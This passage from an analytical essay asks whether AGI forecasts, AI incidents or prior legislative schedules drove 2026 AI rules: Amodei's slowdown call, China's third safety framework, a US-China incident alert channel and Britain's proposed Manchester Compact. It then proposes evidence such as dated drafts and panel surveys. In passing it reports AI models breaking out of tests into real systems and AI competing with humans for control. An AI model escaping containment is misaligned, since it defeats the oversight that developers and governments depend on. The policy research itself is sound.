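Anthropic's interests had changed too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf points out that the company was winning the AI race, had recorded two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He opposes industry self-regulation but agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. A coordinated slowdown could help a leading company keep its lead, so commercial interest, and not only forecasts or incidents, could explain why Amodei changed his position. But Karpf reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, whose companies were not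 in the lead, also responded favorably.

### Beijing's reply

The essay also asked Washington not to sell China advanced chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on China's remote use of foreign data centers. China's commerce ministry called this proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony", as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

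These objections concern chips, rivalry and who would set the terms, not how soon AI could become dangerous, so Beijing's refusal is poor evidence that Chinese officials expect AGI late. That same week, China published its third safety framework, which discusses recursive self-improvement, one of Amodei's main worries. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that the researcher Gabriel Wagner saw "more common ground than people might assume" between the two.

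The framework appeared two days after Amodei's essay, too soon to be a response to it, and the two earlier versions had also come out in September. The 2026 incidents probably did influence its content, since it cites models that broke out of tests into real systems. But in September 2024, almost two years before these incidents, China's first framework had already described AI competing with humans for control.

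### The incident channel and Britain's compact

On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents. He kept chip controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The governments agreed to the alert channel within a week and also announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. They describe the dialogue in nearly identical terms, except that the White House calls its subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

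The channel for reporting AI failures fits the incident explanation better than the forecast one. Trump's government proposed it even though he had called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax" earlier that month. A government can want a warning when another country's model attacks its networks without expecting AGI soon or believing that AI could cause a catastrophe.

However, talks of some kind were already in preparation. ChinaTalk was discussing plans for Trump and Xi to talk about AI safety in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,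 Bessent says*, 2026). This extended a principle that the two governments had accepted for nuclear weapons well before the 2026 incidents.

Bessent expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But two days before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump again opposed global regulation at the meeting.

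Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, came closer to citing a forecast when he warned on 30 November that AI could soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

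Burnham warned of a danger and suggested that it was near, so the forecast explanation fits his proposal fairly well, but it fits his legislative plans less well. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), a parliamentary committee had called for an AI bill in September, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first. Someone who thought the tipping point was months away might have pursued the bill and the principles at the same time.

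### How well each explanation fits

The best evidence that forecasts changed rules comes from individuals. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio gave shorter timelines as a reason for their warnings or proposals, and Burnham used similar reasoning. Bengio's proposal about AI as an insider threat was included in a final text. But the declaration, the recital and the US-China agreement give no expected date, and the 2023 survey came too late to affect the summit. If forecasts influenced these texts, they did so through people whose warnings officials took seriously.

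**Incidents moved both forecasts and rules.** This explanation fits Amodei's essay and the incident channel well. It also fits 2023 if a demonstration of new abilities counts as an incident, since GPT-4 gave people reason to expect AGI sooner and gave legislators a new product to regulate. It cannot explain China's 2024 framework, which came before the events of 2026, or Amodei's June call for binding rules.

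**Rules were already in preparation.** The EU's new powers took effect in August 2026, in the middle of the incidents, because legislators had fixed the date two years earlier. China's frameworks follow a yearly schedule, and California and New York had passed their laws before 2026. Advance preparation explains the timing of many rules, but not why someone decided to start preparing them. It also explains little of their content. For example, legislators added duties to the AI Act after ChatGPT was released, when the Act was already being drafted.

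The three explanations can all be right about different parts of the same rule. In the AI Act, an existing proposal set the timing of the legislators' work, ChatGPT led them to cover general-purpose models, and scientists' warnings probably contributed to the phrase about control.

### Records that could settle the order

Write I for an incident, T for officials' forecasts and S for the rules they adopt. If incidents affect rules only by changing forecasts, then

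P(S | T, I) = P(S | T).

If the incident affected support for a rule only by changing forecasts, then among officials with the same forecast, those who had heard about it would be no more likely to support the rule than those who had not. If they were more likely to support it, the incident must have influenced them in some other way, for example by making them doubt that people can control AI.

Dated drafts would help most in establishing which changed first. EU negotiators worked from documents that set the Commission's, Parliament's and Council's texts side by side. The versions from October to December 2023 should show when the phrase about control entered Recital 110 and which institution proposed it. For China, the most useful record would be a draft of the third framework from before July 2026. If it already described AI's "self-accelerating" trend but not models escaping from tests,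 the incidents added examples to a concern that drafters already had. If it mentioned neither, the incidents may have had a much larger effect.

Interviews could fill gaps in the drafts, but people often remember events in a neater order than they happened. An interviewer should first ask drafters which people and documents they relied on, then compare the answers with meeting records, and finally ask whether a different expected date would have changed the text. The interviews should also include people whose proposals failed, because a forecast that persuaded the drafters of one successful bill may also have appeared in ten unsuccessful ones.

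Researchers would have to survey the same people over time, with the same wording. They could start by repeating two existing surveys. The LEAP panel answered in April and May 2026, just before the incidents, and the American national security professionals answered between April and July. Researchers could put the same questions to both groups again, and ask separately about the chance of losing control and about which rules they favor. If their forecast dates had stayed the same but their support for loss-of-control rules had grown, that would count against the forecast explanation. A single repeat could not show which belief changed first, so the surveys would need to run every few months. They would also need to include Chinese and European officials as well as American ones.
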